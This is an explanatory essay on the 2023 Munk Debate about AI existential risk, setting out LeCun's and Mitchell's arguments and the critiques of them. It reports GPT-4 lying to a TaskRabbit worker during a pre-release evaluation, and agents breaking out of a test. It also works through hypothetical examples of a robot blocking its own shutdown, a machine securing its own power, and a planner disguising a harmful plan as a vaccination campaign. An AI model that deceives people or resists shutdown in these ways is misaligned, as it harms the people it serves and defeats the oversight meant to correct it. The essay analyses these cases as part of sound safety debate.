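# Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell's case against the motion at the 2023 Munk Debate

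## The debate, the motion and two ways of opposing it

The Munk Debates, a Canadian charity that stages public debates, held its debate on artificial intelligence on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Rudyard Griffiths, the charity's chair, moderated before a full house, as the organisers recalled in *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023).

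The subject had reached the general public only months earlier. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with Tegmark as its president, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". More than a thousand scientists were behind the letter, according to Munk Debates' event listing, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A one-sentence statement in May called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DeepLearning.AI's *Existential Risk?* (2023), a sceptical letter to readers, reproduced its wording a week later. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement.

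Bengio and LeCun were old colleagues who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method behind LLMs. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the posts the four debaters held at the time. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, the parent company of Facebook, and a professor at New York University. Tegmark did physics and AI research at MIT, and Mitchell was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems.

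Griffiths interviewed each of them before the debate, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published all four interviews verbatim. LeCun said in his interview that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" two or three months earlier. He said Hinton used to think human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away and now thought it might be 20. LeCun said he did not share Hinton's resulting worry.

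Griffiths called existential risk "a high bar". In the interviews he explained it as the end of human civilisation, or a setback so severe that civilisation never regains its course. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, on stage he used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which likewise covers both extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Mitchell used a narrower definition in her interview, "something that's going to essentially kill off all of humanity". A future in which people survive but machines permanently make every important decision could meet Bostrom's definition but falls outside Mitchell's.

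### The case for the motion

In his interview, Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out. In one, an AI system relentlessly pursues a goal that does not match human goals, and people die as a by-product, much as people who cut down rainforest for money unintentionally drove species extinct. Another is malicious use, which is possible even if a superintelligence (an AI far beyond humans in virtually every intellectual task) is perfectly obedient, because it would also obey a mass killer. The third is competition, which Tegmark thought the most obvious route and the least discussed. Companies that keep human workers and chief executives lose to companies that replace them, armies with human generals lose to armies with AI ones, and people end up with neither control nor any economic use. Bengio, in his interview, argued that a machine with a harmless-looking goal might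 turn dangerous because staying in existence is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. An agent has to survive until it has done what it set out to do, and survival is easier if it controls its environment, including people, whom it may need to please or fool. Researchers call a goal pursued because it helps to reach another an instrumental goal. Bengio added that engineers find it very hard to specify what they intend, so some gap between the instruction and the intention is likely from the start.

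These claims concerned future systems rather than the chatbots of 2023. Bengio said in the same interview that he did not think GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was dangerous by itself, and that current systems could not deliberate before acting. He did not know whether researchers would need a few years or decades to add that ability. Either way, he wanted safety work to begin at once, and he pointed to governments' decades of delay on climate change.

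### Where LeCun and Mitchell part

*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (Karl von Wendt, 2023) describes the format as six-minute opening statements, short rebuttals, about forty minutes of open discussion, then closing statements. Tegmark opened, followed by LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell. LeCun and Mitchell both opposed the motion but agreed on little else.

LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence and then pass it. In his interview he called safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it with making turbojets reliable, which also took enormous effort and could not begin until someone had invented the turbojet. He said people will have to build such intelligence deliberately, and rejected the idea that it might simply emerge one day. They would start with systems considerably less intelligent than humans, which they could run in a closed test environment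 and switch off, and gradually make them smarter. He thought today's LLMs lacked essential components, and he had his own design in mind for a safe replacement, though he said nobody had built it.

Mitchell does not think machines of that kind are close to being built. When Griffiths asked her about existential risk, she declined to guess what AI might be like in 500 years and said that today's systems have no desires or agency and are tools that people use. She saw no evidence that AI would "in any near future" become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life. On stage, she asked the audience to acknowledge the advances in AI "without extrapolating to unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI", according to *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. She also argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already does.

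| | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Is human-level AI coming? | Yes, after researchers invent what is missing | Not in the near future; the far future is anyone's guess |
| Why is it no existential threat? | People will build it step by step to be safe, or not build it | Today's systems want nothing, and society's many layers absorb shocks |
| What about malicious users? | The well-meaning majority will have stronger AI | The only plausible danger, but short of existential |
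| What would sink the argument? | Powerful AI that nobody can control and that companies build anyway | Signs that such AI is close |

The first three rows come from the interviews. Von Wendt's post has a much longer table covering all four debaters, which readers should treat with caution. Von Wendt does outreach work on AI risk and calls himself "heavily biased". The table lists Mitchell's probability of an existential catastrophe as "negligible", but he wrote in a later comment that she had refused to give a number and that he thought her view was obvious. Bengio corrected another entry in the comments. Von Wendt had mistaken an estimate of 10 to 50 percent for the arrival of superhuman AI for the probability of catastrophe. Bengio explained that the estimate came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

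A side that opposes a motion is entitled to two incompatible reasons, since either would be enough if it held. But how strong does each have to be? The risk at issue is roughly a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

Mitchell's argument bears mainly on the first factor and LeCun's on the second. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent, the bottom of the range from Bengio's workshop, and LeCun is right that engineers would almost always succeed, failing say one time in a hundred, the product is one in a thousand. LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid strike, which von Wendt recalls Tegmark putting at one in 100 million. One in a thousand is 100,000 times that, and a difference in the time periods can't explain so wide a gap. Moderate doubts about both factors therefore don't make the risk negligible. For the motion to fail on the numbers,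 either Mitchell or LeCun has to be very nearly certain.

### What the motion meant

The debaters never settled on stage how large a risk the motion required. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." LeCun called the risk "negligible". Both statements can be true, since a risk of one in 100 million is above zero and most people would neglect it. Tegmark's reading makes the motion very easy to defend but nearly trivial, because almost any powerful technology has some chance of ending in ruin. His own estimate seems to have been much higher. Von Wendt's table lists it as above 10 percent, which LeCun and Mitchell would certainly have had to dispute.

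It was also unclear whether the debaters should count the risk before or after people act to reduce it. Bengio told LeCun during the debate that by proposing solutions to the safety problem, he was accepting "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote about the debate a few days later, compared the disagreement to two views of fire. Fires seldom spread through whole cities nowadays, because fire departments and fire codes stop them. The chief of the fire department has to treat citywide fire as an extremely serious problem. An outside observer can fairly conclude that it is not much of a problem, but only because the chief takes it so seriously.

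The analogy favours Bengio, and LeCun's interview gives it further support. LeCun said that systems like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who expects them to reach human-level intelligence through size alone should expect the result to be unsafe too. He was confident because he believed researchers would abandon these systems for something more controllable. A person can accept that forecast and still agree that the research is dangerous if researchers don't abandon them. LeCun would reply that every technology is dangerous by that standard. A badly made aircraft engine would kill passengers, but nobody calls aviation in general a threat to them for that reason.

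LeCun and Tegmark's underlying disagreement is about whether developers would stop. LeCun said in his interview that if safe machines prove impossible, "we're just not going to build it", citing the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which engineers gave up as too dangerous. Tegmark said in his interview that commercial pressure had already overridden the precautions that earlier thinkers recommended. Companies had connected powerful systems to the internet and taught them to write code. He also gave an example of restraint in biology, scientists' agreement to forgo human cloning, but he gave much of the credit for safe medicines to regulators who make companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. LeCun's nuclear car is weaker evidence than it looks, because a manufacturer that dropped the idea gave up little to its rivals, whereas Tegmark's third route depends on rivals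 gaining a great deal from whatever a cautious company leaves alone.

*Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a motion about slowing down research, or about publishing the most advanced models, would have been better. Either motion would have made the speakers say what they wanted done. It would also have divided LeCun and Mitchell less, since they disagree much more about what is coming in AI than about whether to halt research.

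### The vote

At the start, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said the debate might change their minds. At the end, 64 percent supported it and 36 percent opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell, who won because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains support.

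The online system for the second vote failed on the night, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. Von Wendt counted the people visible behind the stage and judged it almost a tie. The organisers then collected ballots by email. An early figure of 61 percent for the motion circulated for some days before the organisers replaced it with 64. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog report from the following week, gives the opponents a gain of four points, while the rounded shares, 67 and 64 percent, are three points apart. Rounding could account for the difference, since a fall from 67.4 to 63.6 percent is 3.8 points.

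A Munk Debates (2023) press page made a bigger mistake when it reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. Three points was the net change, in which people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where von Wendt's post also appeared, the podcast host Robert Wiblin worked through what this means for a lopsided audience. Suppose two thirds support a motion and one in ten on each side switches. Support drops from 66.6 to 63.3 percent, because the larger side has more people to lose. This is almost exactly the swing in Toronto, yet a tenth of the audience has changed its mind and neither side has been more persuasive than the other.

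It is also unclear whether anyone switched sides. One audience member wrote under the same post that the voting page would not load, and expected far fewer votes at the end than at the beginning. The organisers did not publish the turnout. If half of the motion's opponents and 44 percent of its supporters returned their email ballots, the result would have been 64 to 36 even if nobody had changed their mind.

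## LeCun on the limits of language models and on AI that is safe by design

LeCun's confidence in Toronto came from a design he had published a year earlier, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He called it a position paper and wrote that he was proposing a way to combine ideas that almost all came from other people. He began with how fast people and animals learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving systems of 2022 were less reliable than human drivers even after millions of simulated trials. LeCun argued that this is because the teenager already has a world model, an internal model that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. It lets her predict what will happen if she takes a bend too fast, without having to try it.

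### How the design picks an action

A perception module turns the readings from the machine's sensors into an estimate of the state of the world. The world model predicts what would follow from a given action. A cost module then gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. Engineers write one part of the cost, and no later learning can change it. The other part, the critic, learns from experience to predict how high the fixed cost will be further ahead, so that the machine doesn't have to simulate everything. Finally, an actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the cheapest. In symbols, with s for the state, a for the action and C for the cost:

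s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t))

choose a(0), …, a(T−1) to minimise C(s(1)) + … + C(s(T))

The machine carries out the first action or two, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used this method since the 1950s, but LeCun's machine would learn its world model and part of its cost function.

He later named this objective-driven AI. In the slides for a lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he divided the cost functions into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrails, which are fixed safety terms. The guardrails apply to every predicted state, so a plan that reaches the goal through a dangerous state still scores badly.

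Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a warehouse. The short route has a task cost of 2 but passes close to a worker, which adds a guardrail cost of 100. A detour has a task cost of 5 and passes nobody. The totals are 102 and 5, so the robot takes the detour, without having practised on thousands of near misses. This is what LeCun means by safety "by design, not by fine-tuning".

If perception misses the worker, the guardrail cost is zero and the robot takes the short route, which has a total cost of 2 against the detour's 5. The planning rule has worked correctly, but on a false picture of the warehouse. The robot also takes the short route if its world model assigns a 1 percent chance to meeting a worker, because the average guardrail cost is then 1 and the route's total is only 3. A robot that plans for the worst case would take the detour, but might never cross a busy warehouse. LeCun's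 slides allow planning for either the average or the worst case.

In the 2022 paper, the total cost is a weighted sum, and a module called the configurator adjusts the weights to suit the task. LeCun warned that letting the configurator alter the fixed costs in complicated ways could make the machine's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. He suggested letting it adjust only the weights, but that can still make a guardrail fail. If the guardrail's weight falls below 0.03, the robot goes past the worker. LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and left open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

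### The case against language models

LeCun's oldest complaint about LLMs is that they learn from text and have no direct experience of the world it describes. In the 2022 paper he argued that adding more data and computing power would not fix this. An LLM handles uncertainty by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but this method doesn't carry over to video because nobody can list every possible next frame. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out details that don't matter.

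In his 2024 slides, LeCun compares the data used to train an LLM with what a young child sees. An LLM of the time trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. By the age of four, a child has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerves, some 50 times as much. This comparison overstates the child's advantage, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next and LeCun's own design discards most of the detail.

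He also argued that LLMs cannot plan, because they have no mechanism for searching through courses of action to find one that meets a goal. An LLM uses the same computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), whether the question is easy or hard, but it can use more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens. Reasoning models have done this since 2024 by working through long intermediate steps before answering.

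The best-known of his arguments concerns compounding error. An LLM is autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output one piece at a time, each piece conditioned on those before it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 percent and n is 100 tokens, this gives 37 percent. At 1,000 tokens, it gives about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded on his slides that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

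The arithmetic is right, but the formula holds only if e is the same everywhere. If half of all questions are so easy that the model never goes wrong, and e is 2 percent on the other half, the average is still 1 percent, but the model gets 57 percent of its 100-token answers right. The formula also holds only if every error is final. If a model notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate drops to 0.1 percent, and a 100-token answer is right 90 percent of the time. LeCun could reply that his e counts only errors from which no correct answer is reachable. That would make the formula easier to defend, but e may then be tiny, and its size can't be determined from the mistakes users see in a chatbot's answers.

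LeCun's own design also accumulates errors, because its world model predicts each state from the one before. His remedy is for the system to observe the world after each action and plan again. An LLM does much the same thing when it runs a program it has just written and reads the error message.

### Turbojets, mice and orangutans

According to Video Highlight's summary, LeCun repeated his turbojet comparison on stage and said engineers would start with a machine about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved, and only then build a smarter one. He said they could also hardwire emotions such as empathy. In slides seven months later, he conceded that there are endless ways to build dangerous AI, as there are endless ways to build a bad turbojet, but added that "a few good ways is all we need".

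Tegmark objected on stage that iterative refinement suits weaker technologies but not superhuman intelligence. People learned to make aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, which they could do because each crash killed a limited number of people. LeCun's answer is that the equivalent failures will happen while machines are only about as intelligent as a mouse. This works if a mouse-level machine has the same faults as its successors on a smaller scale, but not if some faults appear only once a machine is clever enough to devise plans nobody has tested.

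LeCun also claimed that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In the interview that The Hub published, he said that people want to dominate because they evolved in hierarchical groups, as baboons and chimpanzees did, whereas orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. He added that the smartest people are not generally the ones who want to lead. This is a good reply to anyone who fears an ambitious machine, because it attributes ambition to an evolutionary history that machines would lack.

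But Bengio's argument about instrumental goals doesn't require an AI to have a drive for power, as LeCun's planning rule shows. Suppose the warehouse robot predicts that a worker will switch it off halfway, leaving the box undelivered at a task cost of 50. If it blocks the way to the switch, it can finish the delivery at a task cost of 3. The robot will block the worker unless a guardrail adds more than 47 to the cost of that plan, which requires an engineer to have thought of the switch beforehand.

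LeCun admitted in the interview that he did not know whether his unbuilt design would work, but a moment later he said that he had a solution and so was not worried. He also bet that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years, replaced by something more controllable that could reason and plan. He seems to have made the same prediction on stage, since a commenter under von Wendt's post recalled it and called it "audacious".

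### Who writes the costs?

Earlier in 2023, LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, had discussed the open letter calling for a pause. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun said that new designs would make AI much more controllable, and that the problem would then be to design objectives in line with human values and policies. A month before the debate, Steven Byrnes argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that designing such objectives is the hard part and that nobody knows how to do it.

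LeCun's paper suggests that the fixed cost could include pain, hunger, curiosity, pleasure in human company, and discomfort at human suffering. Byrnes first considers the selfish ones. If a low battery raises this cost and the machine predicts that people may not recharge it, the plan with the lowest cost may be to secure its own power supply. Removing hunger doesn't help much, because an ordinary goal such as designing a better solar cell has the same effect, and a machine may need curiosity to learn at all.

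The drives for kindness are harder, since someone has to turn them into code. Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames for whether the humans in them are happy, in pain, or praising the machine. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and engineers would then freeze it and install it as a fixed cost function. He then imagines a machine that straps people into beds on an endless heroin drip until they thank it for keeping the drip on. The frozen network could score this scene close to the maximum.

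The learned critic has a related weakness. It is trained on past situations but has to rate plans unlike any of them, so it will sometimes be badly wrong. An actor that searches for the lowest predicted cost will tend to find plans whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose the critic correctly rates 999 plans at their true cost of 5, but rates one disastrous plan at 1 when its true cost is 100. The actor will choose the disastrous plan. A better search makes this problem worse because it finds more such plans.

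Byrnes's objection may be unfair to LeCun, since Byrnes admits that the rating scheme is his own guess. In the 2022 paper, the cost module also receives the machine's estimate of the state of the world, not raw video, and a good estimate might include the fact that a smiling person is drugged. But the perception module that produces the estimate keeps learning, so the meaning of its outputs can drift, which changes the effects of the fixed cost. A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might meet his objections, which implies that the original needs changing.

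LeCun seems to accept much of the technical point. His 2024 slides list "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems to solve, along with preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain. He expects trial and error in closed test environments to solve the problem as the machines improve, and he says that societies already know how to set objectives for people and for superhuman entities through lawmaking. Byrnes, who compares the project to breeding a new intelligent species, would instead stop all other work on it until somebody knew how to make the species care about people. He thinks a solution is possible in principle, because most people's brains already make them care about others. LeCun's analogy with law is weak. Companies regularly find loopholes that legislators missed, and laws still work tolerably well because legislators can close them. If nobody may modify a machine's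 fixed cost, its designers can't correct their mistakes in this way, unless people can still switch the machine off and build another.

Bengio and his colleagues have since proposed a different approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own. In LeCun's terms, Bengio keeps the world model and removes the actor. People could ask such a system how likely a plan is to hurt someone, or use it to block another AI's riskier actions. They would still have to define harm, but they would not have to write cost functions that produce good behaviour in every situation. The weakness is that anyone can easily put the actor back by repeatedly asking the system which action would best achieve some aim and then carrying it out.

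### The record by December 2026

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to develop world models. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised about $1.03 billion. The funding gives it time to build the design, but the best published test of the planning rule dates from before he left Meta.

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mahmoud Assran, LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained a world model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. They gave the system a picture of the desired result, and the model predicted where various movements would lead. The arm made the first movement of the best plan, then the system checked the new position and replanned. The arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories with success rates of 65 to 80 percent.

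So the planning rule works on real hardware, at least for moving a cup. The researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, so people did the configurator's job of choosing subgoals. The robot's only objective was to minimize the distance from the goal picture, with no guardrail. The experiment therefore supports LeCun's claim that such machines can plan but has no bearing on his claim that they will be safe.

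LLMs have since done things LeCun said they could not. His slides listed "reasoning, planning, math" among their weaknesses. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A system that could never correct a line would need an error rate of about one in 25 million to have even odds of getting every line right. Claude didn't need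 to be nearly that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again.

LeCun could say that an LLM working with a proof checker is the major redesign he asked for. One part proposes, another evaluates, and the system searches until it finds a proposal that evaluates well, much like the actor and cost module in his own design. This reply would be stronger if the method worked in every field, but mathematics is unusual in that a checker can determine whether a proof is valid. Nobody has a checker for whether a plan will harm people, and Byrnes found that LeCun's design lacks one too.

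Results on messier work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents still fail more often than they succeed, as LeCun would expect, but a success rate that doubles in seven months doesn't look like a fixed limit. Their performance is also uneven. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing code that serves models to users. This fits poorly with LeCun's safety plan, which expected AI to progress from the level of a mouse to that of a cat and then a human, with a check at every stage. No animal stage corresponds to a system that proves famous theorems and fails at routine engineering.

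His complaint about grounding has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. LeCun had said that models built around tokens would struggle in roughly this area. But the five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, and 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. They do have a weakness in visual perception, but they are far from having no grasp of the physical world.

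LeCun's five-year forecast runs until June 2028, and as of December 2026 the leading chatbots and agents still use LLMs. Companies have kept building on them even after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July. The incident fits his description of LLMs as unsafe, but the companies' response fits less well with his confidence that developers would drop unsafe designs. He has also loosened the forecast. At a World Economic Forum session in January 2025, he expected something new to emerge "within the next three to five years", which could mean as late as 2030 and doesn't require LLMs to disappear. They might remain in use even if he is right about world models, since his 2024 slides included a project for a dialogue system that plans its answer in an internal representation and then uses an autoregressive LLM to put it into words.

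## Mitchell on intelligence, superintelligence and treating machines as people

LeCun believes that engineers can make highly intelligent machines safe. Mitchell thinks that most people who fear such machines have a mistaken idea of intelligence. She made this argument in a 2019 New York Times essay on why nobody should be scared of "superintelligent A.I.", responding to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose book *Human Compatible* had appeared that year. Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to return atmospheric carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and works out that the surest method is to eliminate people. Mitchell replied that a machine intelligent enough to do this would not interpret the order that way.

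### Four fallacies

Mitchell set out her wider view in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she argued that four fallacies often lead AI researchers to expect human-level machines too soon.

One mistake is to think that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. When IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, admirers called it a step towards machines that think, but the program could only play chess. Mitchell borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said this was like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards landing on the moon.

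Another is to assume that a task is as easy or hard for a machine as it is for a person. Go takes people years to master, but a program beat a leading professional in 2016. Children play charades at parties, but the game requires knowledge of bodies, objects and other minds that no Go program has.

Mitchell took the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers who labelled code UNDERSTAND and then assumed it understood. Her modern example is a test called "reading comprehension". A program may outscore people on it by picking up patterns in the wording, and journalists then report that machines read better than humans.

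The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Researchers who accept it estimate how many operations the brain performs per second and infer that a big enough computer could match the brain. Mitchell argues that human intelligence also depends on having a body, emotions and a social life, and that nobody has shown that pure reason can exist without them.

Her point about easy and hard things has held up best. Models that do advanced mathematics still get questions wrong on *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of questions that people find easy. The monkey comparison looks weaker. In 2021 Mitchell told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that machines could not transfer their brilliance from one domain to another. He read this back to her on a Quanta Magazine podcast, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She answered that LLMs have trained on everything,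 so "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything". If so, a machine can be useful across most fields without generalising as people do, which Mitchell had not allowed for in her 2021 argument.

### The "dumb superintelligence"

The claim that reason can't be separated from the rest of the mind is behind Mitchell's answer to Russell. In steps, it runs:

1. General intelligence includes common sense.
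2. Common sense includes grasping what people mean when their instructions are incomplete.
3. A machine that wrecks the world by misreading an order has not grasped what people meant.
4. So the machine is not generally intelligent, and certainly not superintelligent.

Mitchell and Russell debated the matter on a podcast that the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in February 2021 (*Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*). The motion was that the pursuit of "true AI" is one of the era's great existential risks (Munk Debates, *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*). According to the LessWrong post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell said that a machine that burns up all the energy in the universe to finish some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call it superhuman. Russell replied with the orthogonality thesis, the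 claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He added that it seems very difficult to write down everything people value in a single objective.

According to the post, Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to steer the future towards a wide range of goals. Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful, as when people refuse to call a ruthlessly effective corporation intelligent. Her argument is valid under her definition, but it settles only whether to call the climate machine intelligent. People would still need to know whether anyone could build a machine that powerful with so little regard for them.

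Steven Byrnes traced the gap to the phrase "common sense". Some common sense is factual, such as knowing that mice are smaller than elephants, and some is moral, such as knowing that it is bad to murder a friend and take his belongings. A capable sociopath understands the moral part perfectly well but isn't moved by it. Mitchell's second premise is plausible if "grasping what people mean" is a matter of knowledge, but a machine can then know that nobody wanted the population eliminated and eliminate it anyway. Her conclusion holds only if the machine also cares. A commenter under the LessWrong post compared such a machine to someone who learns that his parents wanted him to have different desires but keeps his own.

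Understanding people could even make matters worse. Suppose Russell's machine scores its plans only by the carbon dioxide they remove, and has an excellent grasp of human psychology. It estimates a 1% chance that people will let it finish if it announces its plan, and a 60% chance if it disguises the plan as a vaccination campaign, so it chooses the disguise. A machine with a poor grasp of human psychology might not detect that difference.

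Mitchell can reply that the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is conceivable. Every highly intelligent creature we know of acquired its intelligence together with emotions and attachments, and perhaps nothing could become that intelligent without them. This is a fair objection to treating the thesis as a forecast. But it rests on an empirical claim, and sociopaths are a difficult case for it because they can be intelligent without normal emotional attachments.

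### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

Mitchell also objects to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts, wishes or feelings to things that may lack them. In her interview before the Toronto debate, which The Hub published, she said current AI systems "have no agency of their own" and "don't want anything". She argued that people see minds in these systems because the systems talk and because science fiction has taught people what to expect.

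Her example was a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, and had lied to the worker. Mitchell had looked into the story for her newsletter and concluded, "that's not at all what happened". She said that GPT-4 could not reach the web, and that a human suggested using TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and typed everything in.

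ARC Evals, which later renamed itself METR, tested GPT-4 before its release and published its own account in *The TaskRabbit example*. The evaluators told GPT-4 in the prompt, "Your task is to hire a human", and explained that the human should open an account with 2Captcha, a company that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with a $250 balance and a fake name, Mary Brown. Since GPT-4 had no browser, a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what appeared on the screen.

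Within that arrangement, GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker and answered the worker's questions. When the 2Captcha login page presented a CAPTCHA, GPT-4 proposed giving it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this proposal with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and, when a second appeared, jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning, "I should make up an excuse", and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second CAPTCHA too, but it had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the run.

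Mitchell was right that the idea of hiring someone came from a human, and that a human did the clicking. Readers could easily miss this because the description that Vice quoted starts with the model messaging the worker, after it had received its instructions. But she exaggerated in saying that the human was "doing everything". The evaluators describe only one reasoning step that the researcher wrote, and it came before the worker's question. They withheld the exact wording of their prompts, so another hint may have encouraged the lie, and the fake name was already a small deception. Still, GPT-4 seems to have come up with the excuse itself.

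The lie also matters more to the debate than the hiring. The worker's suspicion stood in the way of GPT-4's task, and a false answer removed that obstacle. GPT-4 didn't need to enjoy deceiving anyone or want its freedom to do this. Bengio had said that a machine might need to fool people to achieve what they had asked of it, and this is a small, clumsy example.

### What would count as evidence?

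On stage Mitchell recalled the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s and asked for empirical support for the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence. She makes the same historical argument in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. It cites the 1965 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. It also cites Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outdo them within five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation at Princeton, Mitchell and Narayanan discussed the expert systems of the 1980s. Engineers expected to replace doctors by interviewing them and turning their answers into rules, but much of what a doctor knows is tacit and never came up in the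 interviews.

Experts have also underestimated AI progress. Tegmark pointed out in his interview that three years earlier most AI researchers had thought machines were decades away from mastering language. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could get AI to where it was in 2026. These bad forecasts are a reason to distrust any confident prediction about timing, including "not in the near future".

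It is possible to put a rough number on how much the failures alone should reassure anyone. Suppose that all someone knew in 2023 was that 58 years had passed since Simon's prediction without a human-level machine. An extension of Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives for the next m years after n years of failure:

P(arrival) = m / (n + m + 1) = 30 / (58 + 30 + 1) ≈ 34 percent

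The rule is crude. It assumes the chance is the same every year, and it starts by treating high and low chances as equally likely, which pushes the answer up. But past disappointments don't justify a figure near zero, which would need an argument about the technology.

Bengio answered that researchers can measure progress in AI. He said in his interview that he had changed his mind about the danger because the recent advances had come from more computing power and data, without new scientific ideas. Mitchell doubts the measurements. In *Jagged Intelligence* she reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier problems. She also describes a neural network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly by relying on the rulers that often appeared in photographs of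 malignant ones.

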